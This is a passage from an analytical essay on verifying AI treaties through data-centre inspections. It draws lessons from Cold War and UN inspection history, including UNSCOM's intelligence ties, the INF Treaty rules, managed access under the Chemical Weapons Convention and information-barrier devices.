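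In the American data centre, Lonetree's counterpart would be an American guard whom Chinese inspectors had befriended. Without touching a computer, this guard could reveal which rack holds the keys, where the prover has put its own receivers, and when the night shift is understaffed. The guard could also let someone reach a sealed device for half an hour, which is how long a technician needed to bug a typewriter.

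Testing equipment would not catch a recruited guard. Guards who work in pairs can watch each other, and a guard who doesn't know which rack holds what can reveal less. The prover can also keep inspectors and guards apart outside working hours and make it easy to report an approach without punishment. Lonetree's convictions included failing to report his contacts, and a guard who already faces punishment for a secret friendship has a reason to keep hiding it.

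### Trackers in servers

The most recent reported cases in the AI trade involve location trackers. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put them in some shipments of advanced chips that they suspected smugglers would divert to China. The report, carried by The Citizen as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relies mainly on unnamed sources.

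In one case from 2024, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources said that only selected shipments under investigation were tracked. Dell said it was not aware of a government programme to track its products. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that it does not install secret tracking devices (*Nvidia*).

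Nobody has reported that these devices did more than transmit their location, which would not reveal a model's weights. But the case indicates that a government can add hardware to an AI server between the factory and the customer, possibly without the manufacturer's knowledge. American agents have long been able to add trackers to shipments. In 1985, customs officers intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it.

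Resellers of smuggled chips in China told Reuters that they regularly search shipments for trackers. The trackers they find reveal little about how many they miss. Trackers also have to send or receive signals, so a device that is inactive until a radio beam hits it, like the one in the Great Seal, would be harder to find.

If the data centre in the opening example were in China, the prover would have this worry before any inspector arrived, because its servers might contain American chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to discuss possible hidden functions in its chips that would allow remote access or control. NVIDIA strongly denied that its chips had any.

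### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Executives used the room to discuss technical research and product plans, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Police arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, and allege that he planted the recorder about two days before the company found it. He has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

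Prosecutors said in November that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At a hearing the following week, they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded.

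Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reported that OpenAI said it had no sign that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder in a meeting room could still capture people discussing the details of a training run, and taps, filters and metal enclosures around the racks would not prevent that.

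The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). A recorder that stores sound need not transmit, so a radio sweep may miss it while it is recording, but someone has to come back for the card. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the footage showed the engineer entering and checking behind the television where the recorder had been.

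## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the intelligence services behind them

In Iraq in the 1990s, some UN weapons inspectors also worked for an intelligence service. As inspectors, they had the right to enter the sites, whereas Soviet intelligence had to tamper with typewriters and befriend a guard to get inside the US embassy in Moscow.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. Until Iraq complied, no country could buy its oil. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA in 1991, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the later war, that the Council had expected Iraq to declare everything quickly. But Iraq denied for four years that it had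 a biological programme. It had also destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without inviting the inspectors, who then spent years looking for weapons that mostly no longer existed.

### Lent staff and lent intelligence

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the plan for its successor (United Nations, 2000). States also gave it equipment. Blix (2000) told trainee inspectors in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* that a limited number of states contributed, and that people stopped seeing UNSCOM as representing the UN as a whole.

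TIME reported in January 1999 that UNSCOM had no intelligence section. In 1992 it asked member states to help track Iraq's weapons. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane with its crew and supplied satellite photographs. Other countries sent intelligence and weapons experts to join the inspection teams, including a senior KGB officer from Russia.

An expert lent by a government to an inspectorate works for both. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who first led UNSCOM, told Gellman (1999) of the Washington Post that in 1991 he had caught American team leaders reporting directly to Washington and stopped it. But teams of up to nearly 100 inspectors still travelled through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed before each inspection and debriefed afterwards. Blix thought this a bad idea, and the IAEA did not use the base. The inspected state can do little to prevent leaks through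 a debriefing, because the inspector may carry the information only in memory.

### Scanners in backpacks

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that guarded Saddam also moved the weapons, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone monitoring those frequencies to find weapons would therefore also learn how Saddam's bodyguards worked.

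Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who worked as an UNSCOM inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved their use in 1996, and early the next year he warned members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* by Klevnas reproduces the Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 that gives these details. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq, and the recordings were taken by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The results came too late to help with the inspection under way, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq concealed things. According to TIME, 99 per cent of the conversations were useless.

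In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. American officials said they did so because Iraqis might harm inspectors they caught with scanners. Officers of the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the NSA.

The target had not changed, but one member state, the United States, now controlled the recordings. Only two people at UNSCOM, Ekeus's Australian successor Richard Butler and his American deputy Charles Duelfer, received the material that the NSA considered relevant. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones. UNSCOM officials could not tell what was missing and became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to see the raw material at NSA headquarters.

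### Antennas in the camera relays

In March 1999, Gellman reported a second operation. UNSCOM had video cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid extra antennas inside the relays.

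The antennas picked up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These links use narrow beams that run from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them. A relay on the right hill could intercept them, and UNSCOM needed relays on hills anyway. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer about the interception so that headquarters staff would not get in the way, but it did not tell Ekeus or Butler.

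Ekeus did not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and would have noticed a part that did not belong. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraq missed the antennas even though it could open the equipment whenever it liked, perhaps because an antenna looks normal in a radio relay. A prover would have the same difficulty spotting hidden antennas in the verifier's radio sensors and jammers.

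| | Scanners and automatic devices | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam | Ordinary military communications |
| Who at UNSCOM knew | Ekeus, Butler, Duelfer and some inspectors | Reportedly only Duelfer |
| Source of the account | US officials confirmed it in January 1999 | Unnamed officials and documents |
| US government's answer | It served UNSCOM's mandate, and anything extra was a by-product | No confirmation or denial |
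| UNSCOM's answer | Ekeus had approved it, and Butler denied any spying for the US | Ekeus doubted it, and Butler denied knowing of it |

### Three accounts

"We have never conducted spying for anybody," Butler said (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). His denial is consistent with Gellman's later report, since Butler could not have admitted to an operation that others had hidden from him. In private, he reportedly said that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

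When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he at first complained that Washington had stopped giving the inspectors enough intelligence. He also said that the Americans had pushed Britain and Israel out to control the intercepts alone. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, because of his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given Israel classified information. In February 1999 he added that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

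American officials argued that nobody could listen to the people hiding the weapons without also hearing Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. One senior intelligence official asked TIME whether the listeners were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. This explains why the NSA heard the bodyguards' communications, but not why it kept them. UNSCOM and the NSA could have agreed in advance to delete whatever had nothing to do with weapons.

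Press reports in January 1999 said that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. Officials admitted to TIME that the recordings could provide details on possible bombing targets, but said they had helped only moderately.

The by-product defence does not cover the relay antennas. One UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that when the story appeared, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said it had all been in support of UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether this had been done without UNSCOM's knowledge.

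### Who paid for it

American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but decided to go ahead because the stakes were so high and discovery so unlikely. Cankaya's rule of thumb likewise compares the gain from cheating with the likely loss from getting caught.

Iraq shows a weakness in that rule, because most of the loss fell on UNSCOM rather than the United States. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and by the end of the year the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM. The United States lost an inspectorate it valued, but suffered no comparable loss for the antennas. Two rivals inspecting each other's data centres might deter spying better, because the victim could expel the other side's inspectors. However, the victim would probably lose its own access in return, so it might be slow to expel them.

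Several people noticed odd radio signals before the story reached the press. UNSCOM's technicians detected short bursts of radio from the ground whenever an American U-2 flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and suggested to Tehran that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters in the city. The British intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. A prover who records a strange signal may likewise be unable to show whose it is, and a verifier who knows this has less reason to fear being caught.

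Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, months before the first reports, so the revelations did not cause its refusal of access. But Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and American officials were now confirming part of the charge. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. The inspectors, who had left just before the December air strikes, did not return for almost four years.

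### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Blix, to replace UNSCOM. The change reflected allegations that Western intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM to spy, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that an expert panel had already advised the Council to hire inspectors as UN employees wherever possible.

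Most of UNMOVIC's staff had UN contracts and so fell under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC could accept experts provided free by governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. It had its own income, 0.8 per cent of the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales, and could buy its own equipment. Blix ruled out electronic eavesdropping and told his trainees to keep confidential anything they learned by chance about Iraq's conventional forces. The inspectors travelled through Cyprus instead of through the American base.

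Governments could still supply intelligence, through Blix or a single office under him, but UNMOVIC was to give none back. However, the organisational plan allowed staff to tell providers which subjects interested UNMOVIC, and Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his staff had probably also told providers whether a tip had proved correct.

An intelligence agency that gives inspectors a tip can learn something even from a yes or no answer, because it chose the question. If it sends 100 tips and hears back about each, it can learn up to 100 bits about places it could not visit itself. An AI inspectorate would face the same temptation to report back if a state suggested which rack to open or which hash to challenge. It could remove most of the risk by giving that state only the verdict that every party receives, at a fixed time.

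A UN contract also cannot stop an inspector from secretly reporting home. Blix said that the IAEA would never have tolerated inspectors with a double role "if we had known it", so some may have gone undetected. UNMOVIC's reforms were tested only briefly, because it worked in Iraq for less than four months, from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. Nor did the reforms persuade Iraq to admit inspectors. Iraq refused the new body for almost three years, apparently because the resolution did not guarantee an end to sanctions, and Blix thought that it gave way mainly because American forces were gathering nearby.

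Ekeus thought the Council had made a mistake. In evidence to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he called UNSCOM arguably the most successful inspection regime in the history of disarmament. But by 1999 its successes had come to depend on help that damaged its standing.

The reforms also did nothing about governments that spied on the inspectors. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation's *Blix, Butler "Bugged"* (2004) cited sources who said British or American intelligence had monitored Blix's mobile phone whenever he was in Iraq. Australia's government refused to comment. Butler said in the same report that he was "utterly confident" that the Americans, British, French and Russians had bugged him, and that they had people on his staff. He said they played him recordings of others but never of himself, and that for a private conversation he went to a noisy cafeteria in the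 UN basement or walked in Central Park. Later that year, JURIST's *US bugged UN nuclear chief's phones in ouster bid* (2004) covered a report that the United States had bugged the phones of the head of the IAEA.

None of these claims came with published proof, but if they are true, a state can learn much of what inspectors know without placing anyone among them.

### A hired car in The Hague

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught a team of outsiders trying to break into the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate that checks whether states comply with the treaty banning those weapons. The Dutch Ministry of Defence describes the attempt in *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*.

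Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, landed in Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. They hired a Citroën the next day, and on 13 April it was in the car park of a hotel next to the OPCW, with its boot facing the building. The car contained equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and capturing log-in data, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. The Dutch, who had a tip from a partner service, stopped the operation that afternoon while the equipment was running and expelled the men the same day.

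The team had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one laptop had been used to look up a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the laboratory was then examining the chemical agent that British authorities had linked to the poisoning of a former GRU officer.

American prosecutors allege that the GRU sent such teams when hacking from Russia had failed or reached accounts with too few privileges. They say that in 2016 two of the four men broke into the Wi-Fi of a Swiss hotel during an anti-doping conference and compromised a Canadian official's laptop, and that colleagues then used the official's credentials to enter his or her organisation's network in Canada. The charges remain unproven. According to VOA's *Moscow*, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov,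 called the trip to The Hague routine and said that the men were testing the Russian embassy's computers.

This attack on the OPCW did not require a disloyal employee. If an international body ran AI inspections, its office would hold reports and perhaps floor plans from every data centre it checked, and a thief could target the office, a laboratory or an inspector's hotel instead of the data centre. Cankaya's rule that confidential data stays in the prover's facility would limit what a thief could find, but it would need to cover inspectors' notes as well.

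### Iran and the IAEA

The dispute between Iran and the IAEA is about whether inspectors' knowledge reached an enemy that then used it to choose targets. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Later that month a deputy speaker of Iran's parliament announced that Iran would bar the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, from its nuclear sites and remove surveillance cameras. Iran said it was doing so because Israel had obtained sensitive data about the sites this way, according to Avaz's *Iran zabranio direktoru IAEA pristup nuklearnim postrojenjima*.

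The public evidence is thin. An Iranian outlet published what it called stolen Israeli documents, including an Israeli request to meet Grossi when he held an earlier post and e-mails about a university panel. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, an Israeli newspaper's account, found nothing concrete in them. Grossi said the stolen material probably concerned an Israeli research centre that the IAEA also oversees.

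In July 2025 the Iranian member of parliament Mahmoud Nabavian claimed that Iran had found spy chips in inspectors' shoes, according to the Arabic report *تحركات مشبوهة وشرائح في الاحذية... بالادلة ايران تتهم الطاقة الذرية بالتجسس*. He gave no technical details. He also complained that Iran's confidential reports to the agency used to appear in American and Israeli newspapers before the agency had discussed them. This second claim is more plausible, because many governments' delegates read such reports, but a leak by a delegate would not mean that the inspectors were spies. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, again accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to Iran's enemies, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* from the pro-Iranian Al-Ahed News.

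The IAEA holds that war does not suspend Iran's duties under the nuclear treaty. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board referred Iran to the Security Council that same month. The agency last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at about 440 kg, as of the start of the 2025 attacks, and it does not know where the material is now. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attacks, Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports. None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything.

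Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, answered in mid-November that no inspector would see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

An inspectorate cannot easily prove that it leaked nothing, so an accusation can block access whether or not it is true. The AI designs make leaks through machines easier to check than leaks through people. The prover keeps a copy of every bit that a tap or the auditing environment sends out, and could use it to show a third party exactly where a leak occurred, but it has no such record of what an inspector remembers.

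### What an inspector can take from a data hall

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks states could come to accept inspectors near their AI chips. Almost all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and let inspectors in, despite the risk of physical proximity. But nuclear inspectors mainly count and measure material, while an AI company's secrets can be short enough for an inspector to remember.

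| Secret | Size | How an inspector could take it |
|---|---|---|
| One design choice, such as whether a model uses a certain method | A few bits | By overhearing a remark |
| Encryption key | 256 bits, or 24 words from a list of 2,048 | By memorising or photographing it, if it is ever displayed |
| Floor plan | One page | By sketching it from memory that evening |
| Best place for a hidden sensor | About 25 bits | By remembering eight digits |

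The last row assumes a hall 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 5 metres high, and a position exact to 10 centimetres. That gives 25 million possible positions, so specifying one takes about 25 bits (log₂ 25,000,000). The inspector could plant a device during the visit, or an accomplice with half an hour could do so later. Such a device can be small, as the recorder in OpenAI's conference room was the size of a thumb.

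Limiting how fast information can leak does not stop someone from memorising a secret and leaving with it. The prover therefore has to control what inspectors see and hear, by never displaying keys, clearing screens and whiteboards, and keeping engineers who know the design out of earshot. Arms treaties let the host object to particular inspectors and escort the rest, but escorts cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they have seen or heard.

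UNMOVIC's main reform could not be used in the example of American and Chinese data centres, because each side's inspectors would openly work for their own government. The Americans would have to assume that everything a Chinese inspector saw reached Chinese intelligence, and plan each visit accordingly. An international body could hire its own staff, but its office would become a target, like the one in The Hague.

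An AI inspectorate might also need help from national intelligence agencies, which is what compromised UNSCOM. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on their tips to find secret nuclear sites, and an inspectorate looking for undeclared data centres would probably do the same. Checking a declared data centre needs no tips, since the hashes to challenge can be picked at random. The inspectorate could therefore split the work so that no one who deals with intelligence agencies enters a declared data centre.

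## How arms treaties limit what inspectors can bring, see and take away

The UN wanted neutral inspectors in Iraq, and its inspection commission, UNSCOM, lost its standing when some of them turned out to be working for governments as well. Rival powers that inspect each other expect inspectors to serve the governments that send them. The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, required every inspector to be a citizen of the country that sent them. The host could assume that inspectors would report everything home, so it controlled what they carried, where they went and what they recorded.

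### Tape measures and a camera with two prints

Under the treaty's inspection protocol, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each side proposed inspectors on lists of up to 200 names, and the other had 20 days to object. The host could also strike off anyone who later broke the rules, and that inspector had to leave the country at once. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, slowed the turnover of inspectors. The US State Department's *Inspection Protocol START Treaty* let a side add at most 30 inspectors with each change to its list, and the other side accepted or rejected them name by name. Small batches give the host's security service time to look into each person.

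Most INF inspections involved no more than ten people and lasted no more than 24 hours, with a possible eight-hour extension. Inspectors could split into groups of at least two, and host escorts could go everywhere with them.

Each time the inspectors' equipment entered the country, the escorts examined it while the inspectors watched. They checked that it could perform only the functions the treaty required. Equipment that failed stayed locked up at the point of entry until the team went home. The rest went into tamper-proof containers in a store that opened only when both sides were present, so neither could alter the equipment between visits.

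That test is easy to apply to a tape measure or a set of scales, but much harder to apply to a device with a programmable chip, which can always do something else as well. For sensors in AI data centres, Baker and colleagues would supplement the random teardowns by having inspectors read a sensor's log on site while the owner watches, as the IAEA does.

On short visits, only the host's escorts could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. They used an instant camera that the inspectors had brought, which could make duplicate prints. Each side kept a copy, so the host knew exactly which pictures had left. Someone from each side also signed every measurement.

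The inspectors could enter any building or open any container large enough to hold a banned item, but they could examine smaller ones only from outside. An AI chip fits in a briefcase, so the same rule would exempt almost nothing in a data centre. A rule based on power might work better, because a few hundred chips need heavy cables and a lot of cooling. Inspectors could then skip any room that has neither.

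The protocol put far fewer limits on what inspectors wrote down or remembered. Their papers had the same protection as a diplomat's, so the host could not read their notes. They could telephone their embassy throughout the visit. They owed their duty of secrecy to their own government, which could release them from it. These freedoms posed little risk when the treaty concerned objects several metres long, but an encryption key fits on one line of a notebook. Inspectors in a data centre would therefore have to write on numbered forms that the host copies, and give up diplomatic protection for anything else they carry out.

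### The railcars at Votkinsk

Each side also stationed up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, the Soviets at Magna in Utah and the Americans at Votkinsk, near the Urals. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes Americans patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs, with Soviet escorts present whenever they measured a vehicle.

The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the American team used 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner connected to a computer. The Soviet inspectors had four cameras and measured trucks with a long pole with black and white stripes. The pole could not store information, so the hosts had no reason to worry about it.

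The Americans also wanted to X-ray the missiles that left Votkinsk. The plant had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. According to an inspection history hosted by FAS, the CargoScan X-ray system measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage to tell the two apart. The treaty gave the Americans the right to take such images, and in December 1989 the two governments agreed on detailed requirements for the scanner.

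Despite the agreement, Soviet officials raised concerns in late February 1990 about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays, according to a later chapter of the history on FAS. On 1 March, they refused to let a railcar carrying a missile through the scanner. It waited in a building under constant American observation until 9 March, when the plant's officials moved it out. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

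Answering the treaty question required only a missile's length and diameter. An X-ray may show much more, and if it is recorded on tape, someone can study it at leisure. Any data-centre sensor that stores recordings would be open to the same objection, so the parties should agree on who keeps the recordings before anyone installs it.

The protocol also gave the Americans a second way to check, because they could look inside a missile's canister eight times a year. On 9 March, the Soviets opened one at the American commander's request. An AI agreement could include a similar fallback. If a prover switches off a sensor it suspects of spying, the verifier could be entitled to inspect on foot until the two sides resolve the matter.

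### How well the missile rules worked

Over the 13 years of INF inspections, the United States carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that both sides used all 60 short-notice inspections allowed in the first three years. Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of INF, START or New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons.

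That record concerns cheating by the host. It provides little evidence about theft by inspectors, which a competent intelligence service would keep secret. Both governments kept admitting each other's inspectors, so the rules evidently made the risk tolerable.

New START dealt with a more sensitive object, the warheads on a missile. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, but the host could first put a cover over each one, so the inspectors learned the number and little about the shape. These rules satisfied both militaries for nine years, and the two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 because of the breakdown in relations over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

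### Covers, logged-off computers and rooms chosen at random

Missile inspectors knew which bases they would visit and what they would count there. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a member state to demand an inspection of any site in another member state, including a factory or military laboratory with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can't refuse, but it can limit what the inspectors see, under a procedure called managed access.

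The convention lists what the host may do:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings or rooms at random and keep the others closed
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain places.

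The host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it hides is innocent. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), a set of rules in British law, had already given hosts the right to shroud objects.

Choosing rooms at random protects both sides, because the prover can't know which ones to clear out and the inspectors see only a fraction of the site. In the data centre with 174 groups of racks, inspectors who open 10 groups at random have a 65 per cent chance of finding forbidden hardware if the prover has hidden it in 17 of them, and about a 6 per cent chance if it is in only one. A team that opened 10 different groups every month would have seen inside all 174 after a year and a half, though, so the prover should also limit how much any one inspector sees in total.

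A chemical plant that logs off its computers during an inspection loses only a few hours of office work. Shutting down the machines in a data centre would stop its business, but inspectors who only count chips don't need to see a screen, so the prover can lock the consoles and leave the racks running, provided it has dealt with the radio emissions and sound.

Nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real confrontation, because no state demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but mostly to sites that their owners had declared, where there was less to hide. The United States also added its own exceptions to the convention. A US law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no sample leave the country for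 analysis. An AI agreement would probably attract similar exceptions, and if each party wrote its own, the verifier could lose access to the very sites it had reason to inspect.

### A box that shows only a light

Covers help when inspectors need to count objects, but not when they have to confirm what is under the cover. To check that an object is a real warhead, an inspector could measure its gamma rays, which uranium and plutonium emit at characteristic energies. But the full measurement reveals what the weapon contains and something about how it is built.

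An information barrier shows the inspector the result of a measurement but not the measurement itself. A detector and a computer sit in a closed box, the computer analyses the radiation from the object, and a green or red light shows the result. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States developed an early version, CIVET, whose computer had no permanent memory and so lost the measurement when the power went off. Sandia, another American laboratory, built TRIS, which compares the object with a template recorded earlier from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

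Later joint projects mostly tested objects for agreed properties, such as whether they contained plutonium and whether the amount exceeded a minimum. Russian and American laboratories demonstrated a device that did this, called AVNG, at the Russian weapons centre in Sarov in 2009. Designing one with Britain let Norway, a state without nuclear weapons, find out what it could trust.

A template test is harder to fool than a test of properties, but the template is secret, and the two sides need one warhead that they already agree is real. A test of properties needs no template, though a lump of plutonium might pass it. The minimum amount of plutonium the test requires also has to be fixed, because an inspector who could change this minimum freely would need only ten tests to work out the actual amount to within a thousandth of the possible range.

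The designers also had to keep the box from leaking information. They put the electronics in metal cases, avoided network connections and used batteries or filtered power, for the same reasons that TEMPEST engineers did. Some boxes cut their own power if anyone opened them.

Hidden switches are a harder problem, because either side could plant one. The host could build the box to show green whenever it received a secret signal, and the inspectors could build it to keep the measurement. Ordinary testing would miss both, since the box would behave correctly until someone triggered the switch. The inspectors would like to take the box apart after the measurement, but the host can't hand it over, because it may still hold data about the warhead.

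The usual remedy is to make several identical copies. If the host supplies ten, for example, the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to examine in a laboratory. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it and a 90 per cent chance that they take it home. This fails if every copy has the same chip flaw and the laboratory can't detect it. Researchers at Princeton tried to avoid this problem by using a 1970s processor of the type in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody making it then could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

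No treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm a warhead. Cankaya writes that after three decades of work researchers have not succeeded with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A single modern AI chip has millions of times as many transistors as the Apple II's processor. In Cankaya's auditing environment, each side therefore trusts only its own computers, and the only parts both sides must trust are glass and other simple parts. He would also make those parts easy to swap, so that either side could send one to a laboratory at short notice, much as the inspectors do with the nine spare boxes.

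Physicists at Princeton found a way to do without the electronics. In their proposal of 2014, a beam of neutrons passes through the object into detectors made of a gel, where the neutrons leave bubbles. If a genuine warhead would produce T bubbles in a detector, the host secretly puts N − T bubbles there beforehand, where N is a number that both sides know. After the measurement, the detector contains

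(N − T) + T = N

bubbles, apart from random variation. Every detector gives the same total, so the inspectors learn nothing about T. An object that differs from a genuine warhead gives other totals.

The host could still cheat by preparing detectors that suit a fake, so it has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on the object and which on a warhead they already trust. A set made for the fake has a 50 per cent chance of being used on the real warhead, which would expose the cheating. After five rounds, the host would escape detection only about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers later tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes. The zero-knowledge proofs that Cankaya keeps in reserve apply the same principle to a computation.

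Chemical inspectors already use a milder version. Their instrument for identifying substances can run in a mode that shows only matches with a list of relevant chemicals and hides everything else in the sample. It runs on an ordinary computer, so it suits a host that is more worried about what inspectors might see than about sabotage.

### Mixed teams of inspectors and guards

None of these devices stops a person from remembering what they saw. Cankaya gives one sentence to his remedy, inspection teams with diverse backgrounds, and mentions guards of the same kind only in passing. He doesn't explain how such a team would work, but older arrangements suggest some answers.

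The parties first have to decide who picks the inspection team. If China inspects the American data centre and chooses all four inspectors, all four report to Beijing, whatever their backgrounds. China could instead choose two, and the United States could choose two from third countries that China accepts. The Korean armistice of 1953 used a similar formula. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, the northern side nominated its communist allies Poland and Czechoslovakia, and each inspection team drew half its officers from each pair. The teams deadlocked, South Korea accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of spying, and the teams withdrew in 1956.

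Each pair should have one member from each side, because two Americans walking the fence at Votkinsk could vouch for each other to Washington but not to Moscow.

*Rotation* limits how long inspectors have to befriend their hosts. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* describes how monitors at the missile plants served in turns. Even so, the Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports lasting friendships, and even marriages, between inspectors and hosts. These ties don't imply espionage, but a recruiter would look for the same opportunities for close contact, as Sergeant Lonetree's case in Moscow showed.

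Rotating guards by country can also weaken security. After the Second World War, American, British, French and Soviet soldiers took turns guarding the Nazi prisoners in Spandau prison in Berlin, one country each month. The same pattern around an auditing environment would leave one country's guards alone at the door for a month at a time. Mixed shifts would be safer, but they can still miss leaks. Spandau's warders inside the prison worked in mixed shifts and the four powers watched one another, yet the prisoner Albert Speer smuggled out thousands of pages of notes with the help of a friendly Dutch medical orderly.

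*Searching inspectors as they leave* would require an exception to the diplomatic protection that INF inspectors had. When the prover's staff search a mixed team for storage devices, a member of each half of the team should be present so that the searchers can't plant anything.

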